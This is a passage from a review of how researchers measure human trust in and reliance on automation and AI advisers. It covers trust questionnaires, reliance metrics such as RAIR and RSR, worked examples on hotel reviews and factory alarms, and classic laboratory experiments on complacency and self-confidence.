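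Scharowski and colleagues offer some evidence from emotions that distrust is not simply trust reversed. In their study, trust correlated .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated −.17 and .46. If distrust were the reverse of trust, they reason, the figures should differ only in sign. But the difference could also arise because some people choose high numbers whatever the statement says. That habit pushes all four correlations upwards, making the positive ones stronger and the negative ones weaker, which matches the data.

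From the Army data, Wright and colleagues discarded any form on which at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers. The remaining answers still formed two factors, so careless respondents who ticked the same number all the way down cannot be the whole explanation. But the rule would also have discarded Carla's form, and the dispute is about whether people like her exist.

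Wright and colleagues also compared the trust and distrust scores with participants' estimates of how often the agent erred. Trust was related to these estimates in all four trials, but distrust only in the first. They took this as a sign that distrust is distinct from trust. But with only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

A more decisive test would vary wording and content independently, by adding statements such as "The system is not deceptive" and "I lack confidence in the system". If answers then grouped by content, distrust would look like a separate attitude. If all the negatively worded statements grouped together, it would look like an artefact of wording. None of these studies could do this because all used Jian's 12 statements. Scharowski and colleagues suggest another test, which is whether distrust scores predict behaviour that trust scores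 do not. For now, there is strong evidence for two factors but not for two attitudes. Reporting both averages is still sensible, since a reader who believes in one dimension can combine them.

### Scales that do not agree with one another

Jian's scale was built from words related to trust. Chancey and co-workers instead used a theory-based scale in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), with separate statements for Lee and See's three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Both scales are supposed to measure trust in automation, so people who score high on one should score high on the other.

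Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, analysed data from earlier experiments and found that Jian's and Chancey's scales are only weakly related. Jian's statements again split into trust and distrust, and Chancey's into performance, process and purpose. Two experiments can therefore lead to different conclusions about what raises "trust" only because they used different questionnaires.

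The number of dimensions in people's answers may also change with experience. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes a questionnaire for consumer products such as automated driving systems. Answers from people who had used the product fell into three dimensions, but answers about initial trust fell into only two. Perhaps people cannot easily separate what a product does from how it works until they have used it.

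### Scales for chatbots and language models

The most common way to adapt a scale to AI is to replace "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter their questionnaires in this or a similar way. They warn that people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, and that researchers rarely check a scale again after changing it. Their study checked Jian's scale for a chatbot, but participants watched a recording of someone else's conversation, and the bad chatbot made obvious mistakes. The study therefore doesn't show whether the scale is sensitive to the subtle errors of a current LLM.

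Other researchers have written new scales. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) wrote eight statements based on the management researcher Daniel McAllister's theory of trust between colleagues, which distinguishes trust based on emotional bonds from trust based on competence. They tried the statements out on simulated respondents generated by GPT-4, then gave them to 1,000 people in the United States, 521 of whom had used an LLM.

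One statement was "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". Someone who agrees with it might trust LLMs a great deal or very little, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that many people responded only to its first half. After dropping two other statements, they settled on six, in two groups they call "closeness" and "reliance". Their "reliance" is a belief about competence, whereas human factors researchers use the word for a behaviour.

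The case for two groups is also weaker here than for Jian's scale. Before the cuts, the groups correlated at .77 and some statistical criteria favoured a single factor, so De Duro and colleagues relied partly on McAllister's theory to choose two. The final version fitted well in a separate part of the sample. People with higher scores tended to be more open to experience and more extraverted, and people who had never used an LLM scored lower than those who had. These are reasonable checks, but De Duro and colleagues did not examine whether the score predicts what people do with an LLM's answers.

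*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) used an eight-item scale of trust in whichever LLM the respondent uses most. Respondents rate each statement from 0 to 10, and the score is the sum, up to 80. One statement is about accurate information and another is about keeping personal data secure. A user who gives accuracy 9 and privacy 1 adds the same 10 points as one who gives both 5, although the first might accept a chatbot's medical advice but refuse to tell it her name. Answers to the eight items were consistent with one another (alpha = .88), but as with Jian's scale, this does not show that the items measure one thing. The "dependency" in the title is different from trust and includes emotional attachment to the LLM.

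### What trust scores predict

In the first two Australian studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 540 people each read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The application performed well or acted with integrity in some versions but not in others. Participants filled in Jian's scale and then rated statements about their intentions, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation".

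Statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variance in intentions (the differences between people's answers). Trust did not account for all of this, because the models also included age, gender, education, general willingness to trust, and which version people had read. Its contribution was still large. In the second study, the models explained between 30% and 55% of the variance before the team added the trust scores.

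Behaviour is much harder to predict. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected experiments that asked people about their trust and also recorded whether they used an aid or followed its advice. The correlations between trust and behaviour ranged from −.23 to .71, with a weighted mean of .15. A correlation of that size explains about 2% of the variance.

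A correlation of .15 would be of little use for picking out the people who rely most. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust will rely more than average, compared with about 45 of every 100 people with below-average trust.

The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), again found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A manufacturer that improves its product and sees trust ratings rise should therefore expect a smaller change in how much people use it.

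Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators run four simulated cockpit tasks at once, any of which they could hand to automation. The aviators filled in Jian's trust scale after each five-minute trial. Their scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to delegate a task, or whether they complied when the system prompted them to. The type of task predicted delegation, and workload predicted compliance.

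With 17 people, though, even a moderate relationship could go unnoticed, because a simple correlation would need to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. The aviators also did not use the automation more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable, so five minutes may have been too short for them to learn how good it was.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The 70% and the 2% come from different comparisons, and several things separate them.

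In the vignette studies, people rated both their trust and their intentions within a few minutes, on seven-point scales, for a machine they had only read about. "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" mean nearly the same thing. People who favour high numbers will choose them for both, and people who like to seem consistent will give similar answers. Participants also had no other work to do and lost nothing by following bad advice.

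The vignette studies also mixed good systems with bad ones, which creates a correlation of its own. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, which used chatbot videos, average trust was about 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.25 within each group. If intentions to use the chatbots differed by the same amount, the correlation across everyone would be about .5, even if trust and intentions were unrelated within each group. Patton's correlations compare people with one another, so they are not inflated in this way. Mixing good and bad systems cannot explain all of the 70%, however, because the Australian models added trust only after accounting for which version people had read. Much of the remainder probably comes from asking such similar questions.

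Patton's range is wide because some of the samples are small. The .71 comes from an experiment with six people and is compatible with a true correlation between about −.24 and .97. The −.23 comes from 18 people and is compatible with a true correlation between −.63 and .27. In samples of at least 50 people, the correlations range only from −.22 to .45.

Some of that remaining spread may reflect real differences. In one study in Patton's table, trust correlated positively with reliance in the narrow sense (.20 and .13) but negatively with compliance (−.22 and −.03). Averaging the correlations across both kinds of behaviour partly cancels them out.

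Reliance also depends on factors that trust questionnaires do not measure. In Patton's own experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a search for hostile ships, participants' use of the automation was related to the gap between their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability. Two people with the same trust score can differ widely in that gap. A weak correlation between trust scores and reliance is therefore roughly what one would expect from Lee and See's model, in which trust is only one of several influences on reliance.

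### Trust and where people look

Trust may be more closely related to how often people check a machine than to whether they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −.14 between trust and monitoring, which means that people who trust a machine more tend to check it less often. When she left out one study, the correlation was −.31, and trust accounted for nearly 10% of the variance in monitoring.

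She left that study out because its participants had to click to reveal further information, which takes more effort than a glance. The distinction is fair, but very little evidence remains without the study. The −.31 is the unweighted average of three correlations, two from the same experiment with 35 people and the third from an experiment with six. Weighted by the number of people, the average is −.27.

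*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent support. It combined three experiments that had recorded how often people looked at an automated monitoring task. People who gave higher ratings for performance looked at it less often, but ratings for process and purpose made no detectable difference. This makes sense, because people glance at a display to check whether the machine is working, not to judge its purpose. It also suggests that combining all three ratings into a single trust score may obscure the link between performance ratings and behaviour.

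### Trust reported just before a decision

Most of these studies measured trust once, or at the end of a trial, and compared the score with behaviour over a long period. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead used each trust rating to predict the person's next decision. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 problems each. The study used the judge-advisor design, in which people give an answer, see the AI's, and can then revise their own. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

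Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. High trust therefore went with more overreliance and less underreliance. It predicted how readily people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad.

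Across the two tasks, trust had a correlation of .80 to .95 with switching to the AI's answer and .50 to .78 with overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions that people made at each level of trust and calculated one rate per level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. The correlations are therefore between trust levels, not between people, and can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in Patton's review.

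Suppose, for example, that people switch to the AI's answer 30% of the time when their trust is 0, and that this rate rises by 3 percentage points per level to 60% when their trust is 10. The correlation between trust level and switching rate across the 11 levels is 1. But if ratings are spread evenly over the levels, the correlation between individual ratings and individual decisions is only about .19. The results of Srinivasan and Thomason may therefore be closer to Patton's than they look. Pooling also mixes changes in one person's trust with differences between trusting and wary people, because the most trusting participants supply most of the decisions at the top of the scale.

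A relationship that is weak for individuals can still matter in practice, and a doctor who accepts three times as many wrong diagnoses is a serious problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate people's trust from how they had interacted with the AI. None of their methods could accurately identify when trust was low or high, so an assistant meant to adapt to its user's trust would still have to ask the user how much they trust it.

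## Behavioural measures: scoring reliance against a correct benchmark

Because trust scores predict behaviour only weakly, many researchers record what people do with an aid's advice. The simplest measure is the share of final answers that match the aid's, but this does not show whether people were right to follow the advice.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with ten yes-or-no decisions. An aid is right about seven of them, and a person follows it on seven, so the rate of agreement is 70% whichever seven she follows. She gets all ten decisions right if she follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, but only four if she follows the three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones. Someone who chose at random which seven to follow would average 5.8.

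People can also agree with an aid that did not influence them, because they would have given the same answer anyway. To detect influence, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone, which is the main reason for using the judge-advisor design.

### A hundred hotel reviews

Suppose Ruth has to decide whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. For each review, she gives an initial answer, sees an AI system's answer and then gives her final answer.

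| Aid | Ruth's first answer | Reviews | What Ruth does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps all 50 answers | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Switches on 21, keeps 9 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Switches on 6, keeps 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps all 8 answers | 0 |

Alone, Ruth gets 50 + 12 = 62% right, and the aid gets 50 + 30 = 80%. Together they get 50 + 21 + 6 = 77%. The aid improves her score by 15 points, but she would do better still by copying it every time. If she always picked the right side in a disagreement, she would get 50 + 30 + 12 = 92%. She would still get the other eight reviews wrong, because she and the aid give the same wrong answer and nothing alerts her to the mistake.

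The common measures summarise these results in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the aid's ÷ all cases | 85/100 = .85 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 27/42 = .64 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the advice is right and the first answer wrong | 21/30 = .70 |
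| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the advice is wrong and the first answer right | 6/12 = .50 |
| Overreliance | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ cases of wrong advice | 14/20 = .70 |
| Underreliance | Final answers that reject right advice ÷ cases of right advice | 9/80 = .11 |

An agreement fraction of .85 overstates Ruth's dependence on the aid, because in 58 of those 85 cases she had already given the same answer. The switch fraction leaves these cases out and measures how often she adopts the aid's answer when it differs from hers. It does not distinguish her 21 good switches from her 6 bad ones.

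In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures that separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often right advice corrects a person's mistake, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person resists wrong advice. Both exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for looking at first answers, because it matters whether the aid led someone to abandon a correct decision or the person would have been wrong without it.

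RAIR and RSR are informative only as a pair. Someone who never switches has a perfect RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who tosses a coin in every disagreement averages .50 on both. If a person's switching has nothing to do with the quality of the advice, the two scores add up to about 1. Ruth's add up to 1.20 because she switches 70% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. She can tell good advice from bad, but not well.

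Schemmer and colleagues overlooked this in their own results. They gave 200 people 16 hotel reviews each, and half saw the aid's answers without an explanation. This group had an RSR of about 72% and a RAIR of about 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice. But by the same figures, participants switched in about 28% of disagreements when the advice was wrong and 30% when it was right, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their first answers.

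Sticking to their own answers was a reasonable policy for these participants, who were right 55.5% of the time without the aid. The aid was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers had selected reviews on which it was right only half the time.

A change that makes people switch more often tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found this pattern for explanations that included examples, so reporting RAIR alone would have made them look like an improvement.

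Overreliance and underreliance are the least settled of these measures, because researchers divide by different totals. The table divides overreliance by all cases of wrong advice and underreliance by all cases of right advice. If overreliance is instead the share of Ruth's correct first answers that she changed to follow wrong advice, it is 6/12, or .50, and the matching figure for underreliance is 9/30, or .30. A third convention divides both by all 42 disagreements, which gives .14 for overreliance and .21 for underreliance. Ruth's overreliance therefore ranges from .14 to .70, and it is higher than her underreliance under the first two conventions but lower under the third.

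### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Scharowski and colleagues suggest measuring reliance by the weight of advice, which comes from research on how people take advice from one another:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Ruth guesses that a hotel room costs £100, the aid estimates £140 and she settles on £130, the weight is 30/40, or .75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. When the advice equals her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

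The formula does not include the correct price. If the room costs £145, Ruth was wise to change her estimate, and if it costs £95, she should have kept it, but the weight is .75 in both cases. In a two-option task, the weight for each disagreement can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the switch fraction.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, that scored reliance against correct answers. They found three competing views of what to count, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Ruth's reviews fall into different categories under each view.

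| Ruth's reviews | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer kept (50) | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| Switched to right advice (21) | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Rejected right advice (9) | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Switched to wrong advice (6) | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
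| Rejected wrong advice (6) | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Both wrong, answer kept (8) | Overreliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

The traditional view compares the final answer with the advice and ignores what the person thought beforehand. Ten of the 22 studies used it. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which underlies RAIR and RSR and dates only from 2023.

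The remaining two used the dominance view from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which concerns how far the technology sways people, for good or ill. On this view, "overreliance" is not necessarily a mistake, because it includes the 21 reviews on which giving way to the aid helped Ruth. Giving way harmed her on 6 reviews, and subtracting these from the 21 leaves 15, the difference between her scores with and without the aid.

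These views suit different purposes, so none is simply wrong. A website that wants to know how many of the aid's errors end up in its decisions should count all 14 cases in which Ruth's final answer repeated an error, while a designer who wants to know how often the aid misled her should count only 6. Reporting both figures as "overreliance" causes confusion because they measure different things.

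In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people, mostly recruited from online platforms, and 45% of the studies set tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. This limits what the scores can show about professionals. A lay person reviewing loan applications has little basis for contradicting an aid, whereas a loan officer may recognise the kind of applicant the aid gets wrong. Seven studies also simulated the AI system instead of building one.

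Twenty studies used a two-step task in which people answered before they saw the advice. That share partly reflects how Raees and Papangelis chose their studies. They left out experiments that recorded only agreement, accuracy or switching, and calculating RAIR or RSR requires a first answer.

### When ignoring an alarm is the right choice

Under all three views, whether reliance was right depends on how each case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it using the example of two identical loan applications. The aid predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the loan officer was right to follow the aid for one applicant and wrong for the other, although she had no way to know which one would default. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following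 the aid when you can expect it to do better than you would. This is close to the standard that Dzindolet and colleagues set for the US Army.

Alarms show how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose an alarm in a factory warns that a filter is about to clog. It sounds in 90% of the shifts in which the filter does clog (its hit rate) and in 10% of those in which it doesn't (its false-alarm rate). The filter clogs in 2% of shifts. In 1,000 shifts, then, it clogs in 20, and the alarm sounds in 18 of these. It also sounds in 98 of the other 980. The chance that an alarm is true is

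(.9 × .02) / (.9 × .02 + .1 × .98) = .018 / .116 ≈ .155

A worker who expects any given alarm to be false is therefore right about 84.5% of the time. His distrust is well calibrated, but this does not settle whether he should ignore the alarm, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Complying pays only if

.155 × cost of a miss > .845 × cost of a false response

which means that a miss must cost more than about 5.4 times as much as a false response.

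Suppose that checking the filter after a false alarm wastes 10 minutes, and that a clog the worker ignores delays him 40 minutes more than one he deals with at once. Over the 1,000 shifts, he would lose 980 minutes by complying with every alarm and 720 by ignoring them all, so he should ignore them. A researcher who scored him case by case would still record 18 instances of underreliance. If each ignored clog delayed him by an extra 100 minutes instead, he would lose 1,800 minutes by ignoring the alarms, and he should respond to every one even though most are false.

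The alarm misses a clog in only 2 of 884 silent shifts, so it makes sense not to check during silence unless a missed clog is more than 441 times as bad as an unnecessary check. A worker could reasonably rely on this system's silence and still disregard its alarms.

The right policy also depends on how common the danger is. If the filter clogged in 20% of shifts, the same alarm would be true 69% of the time, and complying would be the better policy even if a miss did only half as much harm as a false response. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* explains that when hazards are rare, designers who want few misses have to accept even more false alarms. Operators who learn to disregard such a system may be reacting correctly to that design choice.

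### Relying too often and relying at the wrong times

The strategy-graded standard requires a calculation of what a person could have expected. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one. It starts from a contradiction in the literature that also appears in Ruth's results. Ruth and the aid together did worse than the aid alone, which suggests she should follow it more. But when wrong advice contradicted her correct first answer, she followed the advice half the time, which suggests she should follow it less.

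Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the aid's answer when it differs from her own. Ruth's reliance level is 27/42, or 64%, the same as her switch fraction. They then compare her score with three others.

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the aid or always following oneself. For Ruth it is 80%.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the text of each review contains enough to settle every disagreement, this is 92%.
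- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the aid exactly as often as Ruth does. With 27 switches, she could at best have made all of them where the aid was right and held firm on the 12 reviews where it was wrong, for 50 + 27 + 12 = 89%.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 12 points, is the most that combining the person and the aid could add to the better of the two. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

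reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (92 − 89) / 12 = .25

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (89 − 77) / 12 = 1.00

Ruth therefore loses 3 points because she follows the aid slightly too rarely, and 12 because she follows it on the wrong reviews. This resolves the contradiction, since she follows the aid nearly as often as she should but needs help recognising its mistakes.

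The answer depends, however, on what information the rational decision maker has. Suppose the length of a review is the only thing about it that helps to settle a disagreement. The aid is right in 22 of the 24 disagreements about short reviews, and Ruth is right in 10 of the 18 about long ones. Her best policy is now to follow the aid on short reviews and her own judgement on long ones, which gives an accuracy of 50 + 22 + 10 = 82%. This policy follows the aid in only 57% of disagreements. Ruth follows it in 64%, so she now relies on it slightly too much, even though her answers have not changed.

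Real experiments have the same difficulty, because each case is usually unique and nobody can observe how often an aid is right on cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. The higher estimate in effect lets the rational decision maker know the outcome of every case, even when it was partly luck. The lower one groups similar cases together. Their main results use the higher estimate, which could exaggerate discrimination loss, but they report that their conclusions also hold with the lower one.

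Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the aid was so much more accurate than the participants that even perfect use of the participants' answers would have improved on it only slightly. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and aids do better together. Bansal and co-workers had avoided this problem by matching the aid's accuracy to people's on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Participants with the aid did better than participants alone or the aid alone. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had not helped further because participants relied too much on the aid. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the aid too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the aid on the wrong questions.

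A designer who adds a warning that the aid makes mistakes may lower how often people follow it, and so reduce reliance loss, without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

### What answering first does to the behaviour

RAIR, RSR and the reliance level all depend on a first answer, but asking for one changes the task. In ordinary work, people often see the aid's output together with the case. Schoeffer and colleagues also note that people may anchor on their first answer. After calling a review genuine, Ruth may stick with that answer even if she would have accepted the aid's "fake" had she seen it at the start. Anchoring would then make her RAIR lower and her RSR higher than they would be if they reflected only her opinion of the aid.

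Doctors may anchor in this way too. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) developed measures of an AI system's influence that go beyond agreement. In *Under what influence*, they report that people making decisions about MRI scans were substantially biased towards their own first answers, which undermined the AI's potential benefit.

Showing the advice at the start does not remove the problem, because people can anchor on the advice instead. Fogliato and co-workers compared the two arrangements in one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the aid's recommendation with the question, while others answered before seeing it. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, but this is only partly reassuring because very different patterns of reliance can produce the same accuracy.

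The two-step task also suppresses much of the automation bias it could have detected, because participants must search the evidence and answer before they see the advice. People at work can skip that search, so two-step studies may underestimate how often they repeat an aid's errors.

In a two-option task, researchers can work out how often a person followed right and wrong advice even without a first answer. Suppose a website records only that the aid was right on 80 of 100 reviews, that Ruth's final answer matched it on 85, and that she was right on 77. From these totals, researchers can work out that she followed right advice 71 times and wrong advice 14 times, and that she rejected right advice 9 times and wrong advice 6 times. But the totals do not show that the aid changed her mind in 21 of the 71 cases and 6 of the 14. Tejeda and co-workers used a statistical model to try to infer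 how people rely on advice without asking them to answer first.

### Long texts and questions with no single right answer

Scoring becomes harder as the number of possible answers grows, because rejecting a wrong answer no longer produces the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an aid that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once when it is right. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. With the aid, both accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Their reliance is virtually perfect, yet Avery gets 82% right and Blake gets 55%. Reliance scores don't measure how well people do after rejecting the advice.

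This problem is much greater when an LLM writes a long text. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested these measures on tasks where the answer is fixed and people either accept or reject it, and have barely explored measures for generative AI.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for a report on what guests think of a hotel. The report makes 20 factual claims, 2 of them false. She deletes one of the false claims and one of the true ones, then sends the report off. If a researcher scores the report as a single item, Ruth has accepted a text containing an error, so her overreliance is 100%. If he scores each claim separately, she has accepted one of the two false claims, so her overreliance is 50%. Neither figure reflects how serious the remaining error is, whether it is a misspelt street name or an invented case of food poisoning.

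RAIR and RSR do not apply because Ruth had no first answer to any of the 20 claims. A researcher could ask her to write her own report beforehand, but then she would have little need for the chatbot. Her edited report may also be better than anything she or the chatbot would have produced alone. Schemmer and colleagues treat a final answer that differs from both the person's and the aid's as collaboration and leave it out of their reliance scores, but careful editing of an LLM's draft normally produces such an answer.

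Some questions have no correct answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and studies which AI advisers people choose when the advisers agree or disagree with them about the decision and the reasons for it. This behavioural measure shows whose advice people prefer, but not whether they were right to prefer it.

Other researchers return to self-reports. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared an LLM-based chat interface with a conventional dashboard for industrial decisions. The dashboard involved no AI, so its users had no AI recommendations to accept or reject. The study therefore measured how willing participants said they were to rely on each system in future. This made the two interfaces comparable, but only on stated intention.

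The framework of Guo and colleagues could in principle cover long texts, since it compares scores and does not require a text to be either right or wrong. A researcher could give Ruth's report a score that rises with the time she saved and falls with the harm each remaining error might do. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the time and each error, and a hotel manager and a guest with a nut allergy would probably choose different weights.

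## Laboratory experiments with alarms, controllers and monitoring tasks

Experimenters can test what causes changes in trust because they decide when a machine fails and who works with it. If trust drops just after a fault, and only among people whose machine had the fault, the fault is almost certainly the cause. A correlation between trust and behaviour does not show which affects the other, or whether something else affects both.

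*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 30 studies and found that differences in the automation changed trust by about half a standard deviation on average. In correlational results, trust was more closely related to features of the automation (.41) than to features of the person (.16). These figures concern only trust. In the classic experiments, people operated controls so that researchers could see whether behaviour changed too.

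### The orange juice plant

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) describes two experiments in which operators supervised the simulated orange juice plant mentioned earlier and could switch from automatic to manual control. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they rejected automation they distrusted.

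Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also lost trust in its other function, but not in other components. For instance, an operator who noticed that a pump's controller was displaying the wrong flow rate might doubt that it could set the rate but still trust the heater.

Distrust spread further in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), where participants monitored two simulated drones while also managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Perhaps the drones looked like copies of the same machine, unlike a pump and a heater. Participants were also doing several things at once, and may not have had time to judge each drone separately.

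Lee and Moray's operators ran the plant for two hours a day on three days, according to Dzindolet and colleagues. Subsystems occasionally failed, whether they were under manual or automatic control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported that a fault went on affecting trust over several trials, even after the plant was working again. Operators' behaviour changed even less readily than their trust, and they rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control during a session, even after it failed.

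These studies were small. Patton listed 6 people for Muir and Moray's correlations and 18 for Lee and Moray's. Muir and Moray's finding that faith comes first, described earlier, has also failed to replicate. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the original procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of the students' trust. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, called for further replications because of that failure.

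### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray explained operators' choices by comparing their trust in the automatic controllers with their confidence in their own manual control. People tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and otherwise to work by hand. An operator who has just run a pump badly may therefore hand it over to a controller, even if she trusts the controller no more than before.

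The time-series model that fitted Lee and Moray's data so well used both ratings. But it also included each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control, and models of this type use earlier choices to predict later ones. Operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control, so their earlier choices alone would have predicted many of their later ones. Lee obtained a similar fit in another experiment with different faults, and found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

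Patton tested the rule on larger samples in three experiments. In one, about 150 students dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching parcel codes on the other half of the screen. Each truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and the student then had three seconds to click a button. An automatic alert signalled when a truck was full, but it was wrong about 2 trucks in 15. After working with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy parcel codes and once with difficult ones.

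Students who never chose the alert had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once and smallest among those who chose it both times. This supports a tendency, but not a strict rule, for people to use automation when they trust it more than themselves. More than half of the students turned the alert on at each level of difficulty, although average trust was about 5.4 and average self-confidence about 6.4 on ten-point scales. Under a strict rule, we would expect most students to have left it off. Students also gave these ratings after the block they had chosen, so working without the alert may have raised their confidence, rather than high confidence leading them to leave it off.

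The other two experiments used a harder task. Participants recruited online moved a ship around the screen to work out which of the other ships was hunting or shadowing it. In the first, with 50 people, an aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. The gap between trust and self-confidence correlated at .27 with use of the aid, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

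When Patton repeated the task with 86 people, the gap between trust and self-confidence had a correlation of .32 with use, which leaves about 90% of the variance unexplained. In trials with only two other ships, the correlation was just .05. Trust alone had a correlation of only .12 with use, and self-confidence alone −.28, so most of the gap's predictive power came from self-confidence.

Self-confidence was also a poor guide to whether people needed help, so they could follow Lee and Moray's rule and still make the wrong choice. In the 50-person experiment, how well people did alone was unrelated to how often they turned on the aid (r = .007). In the warehouse, difficult codes lowered students' accuracy at matching parcels from 93% to 81%, but their confidence in dispatching trucks barely changed, even though they also dispatched fewer trucks correctly.

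### Complacency

People who hand a task to automation may stop checking it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in a simulated cockpit. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the automation's reliability stayed either low or high throughout four 30-minute sessions. For others, it alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

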